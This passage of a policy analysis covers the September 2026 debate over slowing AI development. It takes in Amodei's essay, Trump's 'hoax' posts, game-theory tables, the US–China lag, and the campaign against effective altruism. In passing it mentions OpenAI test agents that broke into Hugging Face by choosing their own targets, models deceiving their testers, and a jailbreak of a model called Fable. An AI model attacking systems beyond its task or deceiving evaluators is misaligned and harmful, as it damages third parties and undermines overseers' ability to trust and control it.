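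About an hour after the essay came out, Musk posted a link to it with the words "Dario is right." The post did not commit his company to anything. Musk had signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, although Berkowitz wrote that he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Musk announced xAI about four months after that letter, so his agreement with a call for caution is weak evidence of what his company will do.

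Hassabis was more guarded. He wrote that the essay's direction was correct but that "the details need working through", and he did not promise to adopt any of its steps. His own idea for AI oversight was a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. Amodei had said in August that he supported this idea. Such a body would partly answer Karpf, because FINRA can fine its members and expel them from the business.

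On Monday 14 September, Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to ensure that humans control AI. It is a safety measure rather than a proposal to slow development.

### The accusation of self-interest

David Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture for almost a year. In August, Fortune (2026) summarised his theory that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, and that the rules then remove its competitors. If testing and auditing cost every company $20 million a year, a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up that had raised $30 million would probably have to close or sell itself. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, adds that limits on open-weight models would leave many businesses with little choice but to pay a company such as Anthropic for access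 to its models.

Amodei had answered this charge in August in a post on X. He said Anthropic designed its proposals to slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. He cited the exemption in SB 53 and said the tests he favours are stricter for the most powerful models. He also said his preferred form of pacing would restrain only the best models while others caught up. On this account, pacing would hurt Anthropic's business.

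Who was right would depend on the details. A limit that applied only to the leading model would hurt Anthropic most, since it was ahead. But if all the frontier companies agreed to advance at the same rate, they would stay in their current order, with Anthropic first. Exemptions for smaller companies can also protect them less than they seem to. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare them the burden of compliance. In October Sacks made a similar objection to a bill that he said Anthropic had written, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and he warned that this would eventually catch much smaller companies. A fixed threshold reaches smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, unless someone keeps raising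 it.

The companies might also have wanted to avoid a crackdown on terms they did not choose. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public could be the industry's only way to do so. The midterms were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

On Monday 14 September, Vice President JD Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies begging the government to regulate them. He said it felt like "a bit of a trojan horse" (clip posted by Rupar, 2026).

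Vance opposed a slowdown and distrusted the companies' motives, but he did not reject regulation altogether. In the same answer, he said that AI was a real concern with both risks and benefits, and that regulation should be smart and careful, according to 凤凰网's *万斯谈美国AI新动向* (2026), a Chinese report that cites CBS. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reports that he also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that addressed the risks and kept the United States ahead of China. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, quotes him as saying that Americans "should not be scared".

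On the same day, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. His view that the companies were asking for their own ruin is hard to reconcile with Vance's suspicion that they were seeking an advantage, since the same rules could hardly both ruin a company and benefit it.

Anthropic's planned share sale added to the distrust. The Decoder reported that the company had filed a draft with the Securities and Exchange Commission in early June. Trent argued that fear helps sell Anthropic, because a product powerful enough to threaten civilisation sounds valuable. Karpf accepted that Amodei was genuinely concerned but thought his commercial ambitions came first, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". By contrast, Altman had just told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026, because it had too much safety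 work to do and could do it better as a private company.

But the essay was an odd way to promote a share sale, because investors usually pay for growth and Amodei was asking for less of it. Stocks slipped on Monday morning at the prospect of a slower AI build-out. The share sale is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it is poor evidence about whether the danger is real.

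### When a company should slow down alone

Late on Saturday night Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that their call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season psyop. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that safety was the developers' responsibility and that the public mood was "becoming a panic". He wanted product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, to keep the companies careful. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks opposed a system in which officials approve each model.

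Sacks was right that no law stops a company from slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training that summer without an agreement. Whether a company that sincerely fears AI should slow down further on its own depends on what it expects to lose by doing so.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. If they make the same choice, they share the market and earn 10 each. If only one races, it takes customers from the other and earns 16, leaving 4 for its rival. Each company that races also raises the risk of an accident, which adds to both companies' expected losses. The table shows earnings minus these losses, with A's result first.

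| Choices | Each racer adds a cost of 4 | Each racer adds a cost of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A races, B slows down | 12, 0 | 8, −4 |
| A slows down, B races | 0, 12 | −4, 8 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | −6, −6 |

When the cost is 4, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if B slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 10 each by both slowing down. They need an agreement and someone to check that they keep it, because each could still gain 2 by cheating.

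When the cost is 8, A does worse by racing whatever B does. Each company should then slow down in its own interest, even without an agreement, a law or an antitrust exemption. The same is true for any cost above 6, which is what a company gains in business by racing.

Sacks's dare is a fair test of the executives' sincerity only if the companies are in the second situation. In the first, even executives who sincerely fear an accident would keep racing until their rivals agreed to stop, so their failure to slow down would not show that they were lying. The first situation can easily arise because the table includes only the companies' own losses from an accident, and a botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would hurt mostly other people.

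Product liability would make the companies pay for more of that damage, which could move them from the first situation to the second, so Sacks's two proposals are more compatible than they might seem. But a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

Anthropic has also argued that a pause by a single laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that was missing. Stephen Downes repeated this earlier company statement when commenting on Amodei's essay. Trent reports that Anthropic used similar reasoning in February, when it dropped a promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. It said that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead.

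In the table, this means the danger depends on whether anyone races, and a second racer adds little to it. Suppose the accident cost is 8 whether one company races or both do. If B races, A gets −4 by slowing down and 2 by racing, so slowing down alone only loses it money. But if B slows down, A gets 10 by slowing down too and 8 by racing. Once both had slowed down, neither company would want to cheat. Each would mainly need to be confident about what the other was doing, and embedded evaluators could help with that.

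The weakness of Anthropic's argument is that any company can use it, including a reckless one, and if all of them do, nobody slows down first. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's belief in a "race to the top", in which one company's good example pushes the others to follow. Altman promised to match the embedded evaluators two and a half hours after the essay appeared, which supports that belief for a measure that requires little sacrifice. But a company that trained models more slowly could lose customers, and its rivals would have a much stronger reason not to follow.

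## Trump calls AI danger a hoax, 10 to 15 September

Trump first dismissed the danger two days before Amodei's essay. On Thursday 10 September, as he left Dallas, reporters asked whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He worried instead that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not "win AI". He said the country led China by about a year.

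Altman met Trump in Dallas that week, on the sidelines of the Republican midterm convention, ABC News reports, citing an anonymous source. Altman had just told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing work on its most advanced models.

By Sunday 13 September, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all spoken in favour of slower AI development. Trump, finishing a trip to Ireland, again played down the need for safety checks and told reporters he did not want to fall behind China (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He also blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating concerns about AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats*).

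### The posts of 14 September

On Monday morning, Vance told reporters that Congress and the administration should agree on AI rules. Moments later, Trump posted on Truth Social that AI needed only one guardrail, a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*). He wrote that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad things. His one example was Amodei, "who is now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". Twelve days before the post, Lutnick had told Axios that the administration trusted Anthropic.

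The same post described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said that "the only one that is happy about it is China". It ended with a warning to "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers".

In another post Trump called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and grouped the fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Basu thought Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement, and the safety warnings as an attempt to deny him credit for it.

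### The call to Jensen Huang

Later that day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, while Huang was giving an interview on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. The hosts of the "All-In" podcast, including David Sacks, run the summit for investors and technology executives. Huang put the president on speakerphone. Trump joked that Huang could design the world's most complex chip but could not work the speaker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*.

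"The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience. "The whole thing is a hoax." He said opposition to AI helped people who did not want America to succeed, possibly "political people" or China. "We're not going to let that happen, sir," Huang replied, and the crowd applauded.

Most reports quoted only Trump's confident remarks, but two weaker sources suggest that he qualified them. The Russian news site Life.ru reports in *Трамп созвонился с главой Nvidia и устроил импровизированный стендап* (2026) that he also said people should develop AI carefully. According to a machine-written summary of the video, which a forum user posted as *Amazing moment as President Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), he said the country should proceed "prudently". If these sources are right, he was closer to Vance's position than his posts suggested.

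### Trump's argument as four claims

Trump never set out his case at length. With the best reasons that he and his allies gave, it comes to this:

1. The danger is invented. No accepted science supports the forecasts of extinction, and many of the people who repeat them stand to gain from the fear.
2. Slowing down would hand the lead to China, which would not slow down too.
3. The government can already prosecute, regulate or shut down a company that does something dangerous, so it needs no new laws.
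4. The AI boom brings so much investment and growth that the country cannot afford to check it.

### Whether anyone invented the danger

Calling AI danger a hoax implies that people who know AI is safe are deliberately saying otherwise. The safety researchers who spoke out in September appear to have believed what they said, and several of them embarrassed their own employer by saying it. Trump's posts offered no evidence that they were lying.

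The claim also conflicts with what Trump said in the same posts. He took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing harmful things, which would have been unnecessary if the danger were invented. "All other things bad" presumably includes hacking, and his own officials forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June because they feared hackers would use it.

Huang made a more careful case. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science". He is right that no experiment or track record supports a figure such as Hubinger's 10%, but for the same reason nobody can show that the risk is close to zero.

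Huang had suggested another reason for doubt the week before, at a Goldman Sachs conference in San Francisco. Speaking about AI and cybersecurity, he asked, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem". Security companies do sell more when their customers are frightened, but Huang has a financial interest too, because Nvidia supplies the chips for the AI build-out and sells more when its customers are confident. If such an interest discredits the people who warn about AI, it also discredits Huang's reassurance, so it is better to judge both by their arguments.

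He also said that the panic had created a "false choice" between fast innovation and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). The Hugging Face attack partly supports this claim, because OpenAI could have run its monitoring software on its hacking tests without much delay to its next model. But other precautions take longer. If researchers need six months to understand why a model deceives its testers, a company that releases a model every three months has to either delay its next release or go ahead without that understanding.

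Unlike Trump, who showed contempt for the people giving the warnings, Huang praised Coxon's "great courage" and said that companies should take whistleblowers seriously. He said any AI company that thought it was "out of control" should slow down or stop for a time. By that test, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence is at least a reason to ask Anthropic whether it should slow down, though he did not go as far as calling the company out of control.

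So the claim that someone made up the danger is wrong, though it is correct to call the extinction forecasts guesses. But that uncertainty doesn't settle how cautious a government should be.

### How far ahead of China the United States is

Trump's estimate of a year was longer than most later measurements. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best open-weight models with the best American models that the public could use. For each open model, he found the first day a closed model had matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models of different ages on one scale.

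On 3 December the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The newest American leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag grows by a day each day until a new Chinese model comes out. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Customers had been able to use Kimi over the internet since 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out.

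The lag was longer in mid-September, when Trump was speaking. Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, was already 95 days behind when its weights came out. In July analysts expected it to narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks", according to Shen (2026) in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. But Chinese companies then released no flagship model for about three months, while American models filled nearly all the top places in the rankings, as the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) complained in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*.

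Other measurements differ, partly because they test different abilities. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on hacking at six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute compared two Chinese models with American ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

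The lead nearly disappeared on one ranking. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, above Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

Chinese models have done worse on some other tests. A commenter in the forum discussion *How far behind are open models* pointed out that METR, which measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, had rated a November 2025 Chinese model as equal to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then about nine months old. Companies can tune their models to well-known tests, which may explain some of these differences.

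All of these studies compare public models. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The same caveat applies to both countries, though American companies were openly holding models back in 2026. The scores also don't measure how many chips each country has to run its models, which would matter a great deal in a military or economic contest.

### Whether a lead leaves time to slow down

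Suppose the United States leads by L months, and its companies slow to a fraction s of their normal speed while China continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by 1 − s months each month, so China catches up after L / (1 − s) months. If the lead is four months and American companies go at half speed, they stay ahead for eight months. In that time they make four months' worth of progress, which leaves four extra months for safety work. The extra time equals the lead however much they slow down.

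| Estimate | Lead, and so extra time for safety | Time until China catches up, at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December | 3 months | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, average since January | 4 months | 8 months |
| AISI, hacking, July | 4 to 7 months | 8 to 14 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October | 6 to 7 months | 12 to 14 months |
| Trump, 10 September | 12 months | 24 months |

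Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two. The measured American leads over China are too short for that, so Trump was right that a long slowdown by American companies alone would probably let China catch up. But Trump also said that the lead was long, which weakens his argument. If it was a year, as he claimed, the United States had enough time for most of what Amodei wanted.

A few months could still be useful. The three to seven months in the table are longer than OpenAI's two-week pause in August, and would be enough to install monitoring software and admit outside evaluators, though probably not to solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve after years of work.

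The calculation assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. If Chinese models depend heavily on this, slowing America would also slow China, and the lead would last longer than in the table. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from its own design. 佘 adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. This is some evidence that Moonshot does not depend on distillation, though it could have gathered training data before then.

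Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" also assumes that the first country to build very powerful AI will be able to control it. If it cannot, it gains nothing by being first. Whether Americans should worry mostly about China or mostly about the race itself depends on how likely they think loss of control is, so the slogan cannot be judged without first assessing that risk.

### What Beijing said

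China did not publicly welcome the calls for a slowdown. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, presents his statement as a response to the American executives.

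Guo may have objected less to the slowdown than to what the executives had said about China. 俄羅斯衛星通訊社's *中國外交部：散播各種威脅敘事只會干擾人工智能全球治理進程* (2026), from the Chinese service of Russia's Sputnik agency, includes the question he was answering, which mentioned both the call to slow down and the view that a Chinese advantage in AI could endanger American security. The Chinese phrase that Xinhua translates as "fear-mongering" is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". Amodei's plan would also have kept American chips out of China, an obvious reason for Beijing to dislike it.

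Neither reading supports Trump's remark about China's happiness, but a spokesperson's public answer is poor evidence of what a government privately hopes.

The day before, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and China's top intelligence official, had published a long warning about AI in the magazine of the country's internet regulator. He wrote that hostile use of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". "Political security" is the Communist Party's term for its hold on power. In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Cowhig (2026), who translated part of the article, explains that cheap, mass-produced text that is persuasive and sounds human could threaten the Party's leadership.

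According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), Chen did not mention the American calls for a slowdown, and nothing suggests that anyone coordinated the timing. He mainly feared that people would use AI against the state, and worried less about AI escaping human control. Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

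China's internet regulator went further the next day, the same day Trump called an AI takeover a hoax. Its new framework for governing AI lists "loss of control" as a core risk and tells companies to prepare for it. The framework is only guidance, but China already requires AI services for the public to pass a government security review and register before launch, which American law does not.

Chen called for more regulation, including specific laws on AI research and use, and for a platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also called for faster work on chips and software, and described AI as a contest between major powers. China therefore regulates AI quite heavily while trying to develop it as fast as it can. This counts against the idea that any American safety rule would give the advantage to an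 unregulated rival, but it also gives little reason to expect China to slow down merely because the United States did.

### The powers Trump said he already had

On 14 September Trump wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He named no statute. He also did not explain what his administration had stopped Amodei from doing, and the White House did not immediately answer when Axios asked about it. The closest he came to naming a crime was his threat to "Treasonists". The Constitution limits treason to waging war against the United States or helping its enemies, which does not cover writing an essay in favour of slower AI development.

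ABC News mentioned two actions against Anthropic that he may have had in mind, the Pentagon's designation and the June export controls. The designation arose from a contract dispute and the export controls from a jailbreak, and neither dealt with a model acting against its developer's wishes.

Several federal laws could apply to an AI company. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer intentionally, and prosecutors could use it against a person who told an AI agent to attack a hospital. They would struggle to use it against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended it. The act was written for human hackers, and a court would have to decide whose intention counts when the agents choose the target themselves.

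The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a company falsely claimed that outside evaluators had approved a model, the commission could sue. It cannot order an honest company to train its models more slowly, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence.

Trump had scrapped Biden's requirement that developers report their safety tests. His order against state AI laws also threatened California's SB 53, one of the few rules aimed at this kind of danger.

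The June export controls are better evidence for Trump's claim. They took a model off the market within hours, without a new law. A president willing to use such controls aggressively can put great pressure on any company with foreign customers or staff.

But officials knew about Fable's jailbreak because Amazon's chief executive had told them. OpenAI did not understand what its agents were doing to Hugging Face until after the break-in, and the government could not have stopped a test it knew nothing about, whatever its power to punish the company later. The testing order Trump signed in June does not close this gap, because it is voluntary and covers models nearly ready for release. Punishing companies afterwards may make them more careful, but it is little use against an irreversible disaster.

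A strong president can also control AI companies only while in office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029, almost two years before the date in Coxon's warning. Anyone who trusts Trump to control these companies must also trust his successor, or want Congress to write the controls into law.

### What a slowdown would cost

Trump was already defending the AI boom before he turned to AI safety. On 31 August he said that communities that turned away data centres would end up "backwards and poor". He warned them against killing the "Golden Goose" and said that China "could not be happier", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’*. Two weeks later he used the same line about China against people who feared that AI could cause human extinction.

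Many Republicans did not want this fight so close to the midterms. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) called data centres one of the most toxic issues in the country. But Gioino's *Trump calls data center opponents ‘backwards and poor’* (2026) described the industry as propping up the economy. In a phone call with Huang, Trump called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and said it was bigger than the internet.

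American technology stocks slumped on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, as traders worried that a slowdown would lead companies to spend less on AI. Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, fell 3.4%.

The fall in share prices supports Trump's view that slower development has an economic cost. It was modest, which suggests that investors expected either a mild slowdown or none. Share prices barely measure the danger from AI itself, because an investor who expects everyone to die gains nothing by selling.

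Trump also combined two disputes that only partly overlap when he attacked an alleged conspiracy against "AI and Data Centers". Most local opponents of data centres worry about matters such as electricity bills. Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. That would probably reduce demand for new chips, but companies would still need data centres to run their existing models.

Whether the AI boom is too valuable to slow depends on how much danger a slowdown would remove. Suppose delaying AI progress by a year would cost the American economy $1 trillion, about 3% of its annual output. American regulators have typically valued preventing one death at $10 million or more. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3,400 trillion, so the delay would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of everyone dying by one in 3,400, or about 0.03 percentage points.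 Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% estimate would only have to believe that an extra year of safety work could lower the risk to 9.97%.

Delay could also lead to deaths. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within a decade. About three million Americans die each year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 1.5 million more deaths, or 0.44% of the population. To offset them, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.44 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 10% might still favor the delay, but for someone who puts it at 0.1%, Trump's fourth claim is right and they should oppose the delay, because even removing the risk entirely would not make up for the deaths.

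## The campaign against effective altruism and Amodei, 14 to 24 September

On the day Trump called AI risks a hoax, a Pentagon account on X posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would "continue to be AI DOMINANT!" News outlets generally attributed the post to the whole Defense Department, but a participant in the forum discussion *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)* pointed out that the account, @DoWCTO, belongs to the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretary, Emil Michael, had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and written the memo that justified calling the company a supply-chain risk.

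Later that day the account shared a clip of Michael on Fox News. He said effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", Scribner reports. He also called the ideology "dangerous", according to Forlini.

A second post followed on 16 September. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) describes it as a picture of Trump with a raised fist in front of the Pentagon, captioned "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The caption echoed Trump's 2019 promise that America would never be a socialist country. The next day, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was portraying effective altruists as the enemy.

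Trump himself attacked Amodei and an unnamed "conspiracy" that week. Someone in the forum discussion asked whether Trump had personally shared the slogan about effective altruism, and nobody gave an example.

The posts came at an awkward time for the Pentagon, because the D.C. Circuit was about to rule on whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its views. They had little bearing on the case because they came six months after the designation, but they make it harder to believe that Anthropic's ideas played no part in the dispute.

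### Hegseth's words were seven months old

Forlini includes Hegseth in a "chorus" of officials who had lately turned on effective altruism, and quotes his remark about "sanctimonious rhetoric" alongside the September posts without giving its date. Hegseth posted the remark on 27 February, the day he announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Peacock (2026) reproduced the post that same day in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*.

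Hegseth also had a different target. He accused Anthropic of using the language of effective altruism as a cover while it tried to "strong-arm" the military over a contract, and he said nothing about extinction or a slowdown. Scribner's report from the week of the September posts quotes Michael and Sacks but not Hegseth. The Pentagon's part in the new campaign therefore seems to have come mainly from Michael's office, a narrower source than "a chorus of Trump officials" suggests.

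### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In September, David Sacks also repeated his longstanding charge that groups linked to effective altruism were pushing for rules that would handicap the United States. He had used the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025, when he was still the White House's AI czar, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted it in April.

*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied for evidence on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict AI regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. By her count, these donors had together spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI, with Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy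 by far the largest funder.

The sum is plausible, since Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed more than half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2024 and 2025 alone. Sacks also said the money had paid for a propaganda campaign that turned Americans against AI. As proof, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

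That comparison proves very little. The figures match those in an Ipsos survey that Stanford University publicised in its 2025 AI Index. Canadians (40%) and the Dutch (36%) were about as doubtful as Americans in that survey. Even if American donors' propaganda explained the American figure, Sacks would need another explanation for the Dutch one. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors talk about.

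Weiss-Blatt argues that the network is "top down", not grassroots. Adelstein replied that her own map shows hundreds of separate laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, which share a vocabulary but don't necessarily coordinate. Both descriptions can be true, since a few people may fund many groups without telling them what to say.

### The memo

In the week of 21 September a memo about effective altruism began circulating inside the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. A later AFP report published by eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), however, calls it "a White House memo". The adviser wrote it with Trump in mind, but neither account establishes that Trump read it or that it became official policy.

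The memo portrayed effective altruism as a fringe, cultish group and placed Amodei at its foundation. Under the label "The Anthropic knot", the adviser listed Dario and Daniela Amodei and the philanthropy that Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, once led. The adviser also mentioned Bankman-Fried and included topics likely to disturb a conservative reader, such as abortion, veganism and legal protections for "digital minds", but did not directly tie these topics to Amodei.

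Whether veganism is admirable or silly, and whether a movement is "out of touch" with America, depends on the reader's values. "Cultish" is partly a factual claim, and it describes effective altruism poorly, because the movement has no leader and its members publicly attack one another's favourite causes and companies. The memo also makes six claims that anyone can check.

| Claim | Finding |
|---|---|
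| Effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" | Partly true |
| The Amodeis helped build the movement | Exaggerated |
| It puts "foreigners over citizens" | False as a principle, but much of its charity goes abroad |
| It puts "shrimp over families" | False as a principle, but its arithmetic can favour shrimp |
| It puts future people over the living | True of some longtermists |
| It puts machine minds over Americans | False of the movement as a whole |

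### Whether the movement built the field of AI safety

Effective altruist donors funded much of the AI safety field, and people sympathetic to the movement say so. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the movement's New York conference in October, told AFP that without "those pioneers" nobody would be taking the issue very seriously. He had at first found the movement's interest in AI off-putting.

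But worry about AI is older than the effective altruism movement. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute dates from 2000, nine years before Giving What We Can.

"Doom pipeline" also describes only some of what the money produced. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues published a method for training AI on people's judgements about which of two results is better. They were interested in safety, but OpenAI later used a version of the method to turn its language models into ChatGPT. A critic of AI could reasonably complain that safety researchers had helped to start the commercial race, which is nearly the reverse of the memo's complaint.

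### Whether the Amodeis founded it

Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile history, dates the organised movement to the launch of the Centre for Effective Altruism in February 2012. It names Toby Ord, William MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson as founders. The Amodeis are not among them, nor among the founders of Giving What We Can or GiveWell.

Dario Amodei was an early supporter of effective altruism. He was among the first fifty people to take the Giving What We Can pledge, and he advised Open Philanthropy. Even Torres (2026), who thinks the movement is a dangerous cult, describes him as an early member and not a founder, calling him "among the very first EAs" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. The claim that she was a founder is weaker still for Daniela Amodei, whose main link to the movement is her marriage to Karnofsky.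 Karnofsky built two of the movement's central institutions, so the memo could accurately have said that a builder of the movement married into Anthropic's leadership and later took a job there.

### Whether it ranks foreigners, shrimp and machines above Americans

Effective altruists aim to count people equally wherever they live. Compact, a magazine critical of the movement, describes its creed as the belief that every sentient being has "the same moral claim" on every other. Many people will reject that belief, but it differs from the view that foreigners matter more.

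Much of the money does go abroad. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), effective altruists calculate that the neediest places are usually poor countries, and they treat a personal connection to a local food bank or hospital as a distraction. A struggling family in Ohio will therefore get little from such a donor. Forlini notes that some members have also argued for open borders, which gives the memo's author some evidence.

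But where donors send their money does not show whom they value most. In the earlier example, bed nets saved forty times as many lives as cancer treatment in a rich country for the same money. An "America First" donor who thought an American's life was worth thirty foreigners' lives would still buy the nets, and would have reason to give at home only if they valued an American's life more than forty times as highly as a foreigner's.

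The line about shrimp refers to real campaigns by some effective altruists on behalf of farmed shrimp. One charity they support gives farms equipment that stuns the animals before slaughter. A donor could believe that saving a human life is a million times as good as sparing one shrimp a painful death, and still give to the shrimp. If $1,000 spares a million shrimp, that donor considers the gift as good as saving one human life, while $1,000 of bed nets saves only a fifth of a life on average.

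This answers the charge that the movement ranks shrimp above families, but it also shows what many people find alarming about the movement's methods. The result depends entirely on the figure of one millionth, which is a guess, because nobody knows whether or how much a shrimp suffers. A critic can fairly say that a guess multiplied by an enormous number should not decide where money goes. Most effective altruists seem cautious about this too, since animal charities receive much less of the movement's money than charities for people do.

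The claim about "future hypothetical people" has better support. In a 2019 working paper, MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves argued that someone judging an action can often start by ignoring its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years, because the people who might live after that are so numerous that their interests would usually decide the matter. It is fair to say this puts future people first, though many effective altruists are not longtermists.

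Some people in the movement study whether AI systems could have feelings that matter morally. Anthropic started a research programme on this question in 2025 and has let some Claude models end abusive conversations. The memo leaves this out, apparently because its author missed it, although it is one of the few items on the list with a direct connection to the company. Taking the question seriously does not mean preferring software to Americans.

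Williams (2026), who wants AI stopped, makes a stronger version of this charge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that the movement has become too open to handing the future to AI. A few people do think it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, a view sometimes called successionism. But the movement as a whole seems unlikely to hold that view, since it spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year trying to prevent human extinction.

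### The case that a small network has too much influence

The most serious objection to effective altruism is that a few unelected donors pay for much of the work that informs legislators about the dangers of AI. The movement they belong to is far more left-wing, male and highly educated than the country's population.
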